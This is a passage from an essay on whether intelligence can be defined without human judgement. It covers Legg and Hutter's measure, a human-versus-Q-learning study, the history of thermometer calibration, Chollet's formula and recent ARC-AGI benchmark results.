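Block's machine also shows that the meaning claim is incomplete. The same judge might call the machine intelligent while typing to it and take this back after opening the cabinet. A defender of the claim has to say which judgement counts, and the obvious choice is the better-informed one. But the judge changed her mind because she learned that the machine had worked nothing out. If that is a good reason, then it explains why the machine isn't intelligent, and her judging it so does not. The word "funny" is different, because someone who learns how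 a comedian put a joke together may still laugh, and it is hard to see what could show that a joke everybody laughs at isn't funny.

### What impresses people

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for not starting from human judgement was that what impresses people is complicated and varies with the observer. He wanted to explain the human sense of what is impressive in terms of optimization power, as in his reply about the ten million digits. He suggested that chess might seem pointless to a mind far beyond ours because a simple program like Deep Blue can play it.

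Yudkowsky made a similar point about checkers, for which researchers had recently written a program that plays provably perfect moves. He considered it absurd to conclude that playing checkers no longer required optimization because an easy solution existed. He called the program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from the standard starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient.

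His argument shows that impressiveness is a poor concept to build a definition on, but not that people mean anything simpler when they ask who is intelligent. The taste of a strawberry also depends on complicated facts about chemistry and tongues, but a grower who wants to know whether hers taste good still has to ask the people who eat them.

### Agreement with intuition

Legg and Hutter want a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on the opinions of human judges, and they describe theirs as objective and in no way anthropocentric. They also defend it by showing that it ranks simple agents in a sensible order. For example, an agent that remembers two rounds outranks one that remembers only the last one, "as we would intuitively expect".

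The evidence claim makes these positions compatible. Newton's law of gravitation doesn't mention astronomers, though their observations are a reason to believe it. Similarly, a formula for intelligence can leave out human judges even if people use their own judgement to choose between formulas.

But this agreement with human judgement comes from easy cases. Almost any sensible measure would rank a program that learns above one that acts at random, so getting this right is little reason to prefer one measure to another. A better test would compare agents that most people consider very unequal in intelligence but whose scores under a formula might not differ much.

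In one such check, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave twenty people and Q-learning, a standard learning program, the same test, based on ideas close to Legg and Hutter's. A player moves between cells, shown on screen as coloured squares. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, move among the same cells by repeating one fixed pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. The player has to find out which is which, and the figures have neutral symbols so that people get no hint.

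Each player did seven exercises, starting with three cells and 20 moves and ending with nine cells and 80 moves. The score was the average reward per move, which can range from −1 to 1. A player who moves at random can expect a score of zero.

The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported statistics are consistent with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. The sample was small, but these results make a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

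The test worked as its theory predicted in one respect. People and Q-learning both scored lower on exercises with more complex patterns, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44 respectively. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed. If they had tested only people, or only programs, they might have considered the result a success.

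Instead, they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the scores didn't reflect the real difference between it and a person. They had tuned the program beforehand by trying 400 combinations of its two settings on similar exercises, which may partly explain the scores. But they mainly suspected the choice of environments. Short patterns were the most likely to appear, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. They recommended giving more weight to environments that reward social skills and the gradual accumulation of knowledge.

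Another possible explanation for the scores is that people have little advantage over a simple program when nothing they already know is useful. Legg and Hutter had allowed for this when they wrote that some learning programs might score almost as well as people. If so, the test was accurate, and people owe much of their success elsewhere to their knowledge of the world.

We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues relied on their conviction that people are more intelligent, and they had good grounds for it, since people can write a Q-learning program, which can't itself write anything. But evidence can be outweighed, so if no score could have changed their minds, they were treating human judgement as part of the meaning of "intelligent" rather than as evidence.

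### How thermometers overruled the skin

People came to give thermometers more weight than their own sense of warmth, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out when they compared intelligence tests with thermometers. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history in detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

The earliest thermometers had no numbered scale, only a fluid that rose or fell, but even these could correct judgements of temperature made by touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and people trust it over their hands.

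To get a numbered scale, thermometer makers marked the levels at which water froze and boiled and divided the distance between them evenly. But different fluids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. To settle which was right, makers had to find out which fluid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but that required a thermometer already known to be right. A definition of intelligence has much the same problem when choosing its settings requires already knowing which agents are intelligent.

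In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures, so he preferred air. He didn't need a theory of heat or his sense of touch to make this comparison.

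Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This answers well the complaint that a measure can't improve on the intuitions that support it. Felt warmth was essential at first, but it later became one source of evidence among others, and not the best.

Psychologists, who came to trust Binet's scale over teachers' opinions, also have some of the agreement that Regnault looked for. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests, correctly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. But those tests were designed for people, and agreement between tests is much weaker for machines. The following scores, in per cent, are from ARC Prize's *Results* and cover two of the puzzle tests that the ARC Prize foundation runs for AI systems.

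| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4 | 10.05 |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same score on ARC-AGI-2 but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scores higher than Grok 4.7 on ARC-AGI-2 but lower on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this may be due to differences in how the models were tested, which the results table doesn't include. ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration, so the two tests weren't meant to be interchangeable. The results do agree to some extent, since every model that scores over 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 scores over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

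Thermometers can also put things in the wrong order. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so the level in a water thermometer would fall when it should rise. Mercury, alcohol and air all expand over that range, so people rejected water as a measure rather than doubting that temperature was real. To reject an intelligence test on the same grounds, researchers would need a similar majority of independent tests that rank people and machines in the same order.

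They would also need fixed points. Water froze at nearly the same temperature in every laboratory, but the tasks people choose as signs of intelligence, such as arithmetic and chess, lost that status once machines could do them. Physicists also came to explain temperature by the motion of molecules, an example that Chen takes from Carnap to show how an exact concept connects with the rest of a science. Intelligence has no equally successful theory behind it. Iteration may still succeed for intelligence, since thermometry also looked unpromising at first. But people have more reason to trust a thermometer over their sense of touch than to accept any present formula that rates Q-learning as intelligent as they are.

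### Chollet's open yardstick

The settings claim gives human judgement a more modest role. The theorems about reference machines show that mathematics alone won't produce a ranking of agents, so people might as well choose the settings openly, according to what they care about. The AI researcher François Chollet does this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In the summary by ARC Prize, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Leaving out some weights, his formula is

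intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. The other three quantities are shares of the information in a task's solution, and Chollet measures that information by Kolmogorov complexity. *Generalization difficulty* is the share missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples. *Priors* are the share the system contained from the start, and *experience* is the share it took in during training.

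Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with a tenth of the solution. One takes in another tenth during training and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, while the other needs seven tenths and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.6. A look-up table that contains the whole solution from the start has priors of 1, so it scores 0.5 even with a skill of 1. Chollet can therefore rank Block's machine below a quick learner, which Legg and Hutter refuse to do.

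Chollet averages only over the range of tasks that people can handle. He argues that a system can be intelligent only over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we know how to evaluate. He also wants tests to draw only on knowledge that nearly everyone acquires early in life, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers, so that speaking a particular language or having read an encyclopedia gives no advantage.

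Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it contains Kolmogorov complexity and so depends on a reference machine. It is also very hard to tell how much of a puzzle's solution a language model already contained after training on much of the internet. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's paper, count how many new puzzles a system solves, which requires neither calculation. Some of the puzzles are kept private.

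The designers of ARC-AGI-2 selected its tasks by testing them on people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and that the designers kept only tasks that at least two people solved. The group therefore scores 100 per cent by design, though a single person might score much less. The same report describes ARC tasks as hard for AI and easy for humans.

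With this method of selection, a designer who wanted the opposite result could fill a test with twelve-digit multiplications and conclude that people have hardly any intelligence. Chollet could reply that he claimed to measure only human-like generality. That is fair, but the test then measures how much of the human range a machine covers, and a machine gets no credit for abilities that people lack.

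### Where the ARC tests stand

Machines have now covered nearly all of the range that these tests sample.

| Test | Human results | Earlier AI result | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people scored 97% and 98% | | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 37.6% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People solved every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

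The 37.6 per cent score was the highest that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model by then. Entrants in the foundation's prize competition have also improved, although their programs have to run offline. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3 is closest to Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a system needs. It consists of small games without instructions, and players have to discover both the rules and the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level of a game is

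(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human standard is 10 therefore gets 1 per cent for that level. One that needs 5 gets 100 per cent, the same as one that needs 10, so the score doesn't measure how far an AI exceeds the standard.

An AI's result can also depend greatly on which human sets the standard. The Decoder reported that at launch the standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model with the median player among those who completed each level, and Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels. If the median player needs 20 actions, the second-best 12 and an AI 15, the AI beats the median player but scores only (12/15)², or 64 per cent, against the second-best.

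The test setup made an even bigger difference to Astra's score. In the standard setup, which is the same for all companies' models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. In a second setup, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, its best score was 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and now reports both results. The second setup seems closer to the human test in one respect, since human players could remember their thoughts between moves.

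Counting actions also leaves out what the computation costs. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, so this comes to at least $139 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 for a game they completed. Chollet's formula penalises experience but not computation, so Astra can be more efficient than people by his definition even if it costs far more per game.

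The designers' choice of settings didn't determine the result. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and it admits that frontier models proved it wrong. The test therefore has an advantage over one whose designers would reject any result they found hard to believe.

The foundation's position on general intelligence stayed the same, however. In the spring, when every model still scored below 1 per cent, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards it, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize had also warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. When scores did improve, it called this meaningful progress but declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite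 goals, unlike much of the real world.

Others judged the same model differently. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Anyone calibrating a measure against human judgement would first have to decide whose judgement to use.

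ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Until now it has selected tasks by keeping the ones that a few untrained volunteers can solve, but that method would hardly work for these tests. People would also again have to judge the results, because no one can write the answer key for an invention in advance.
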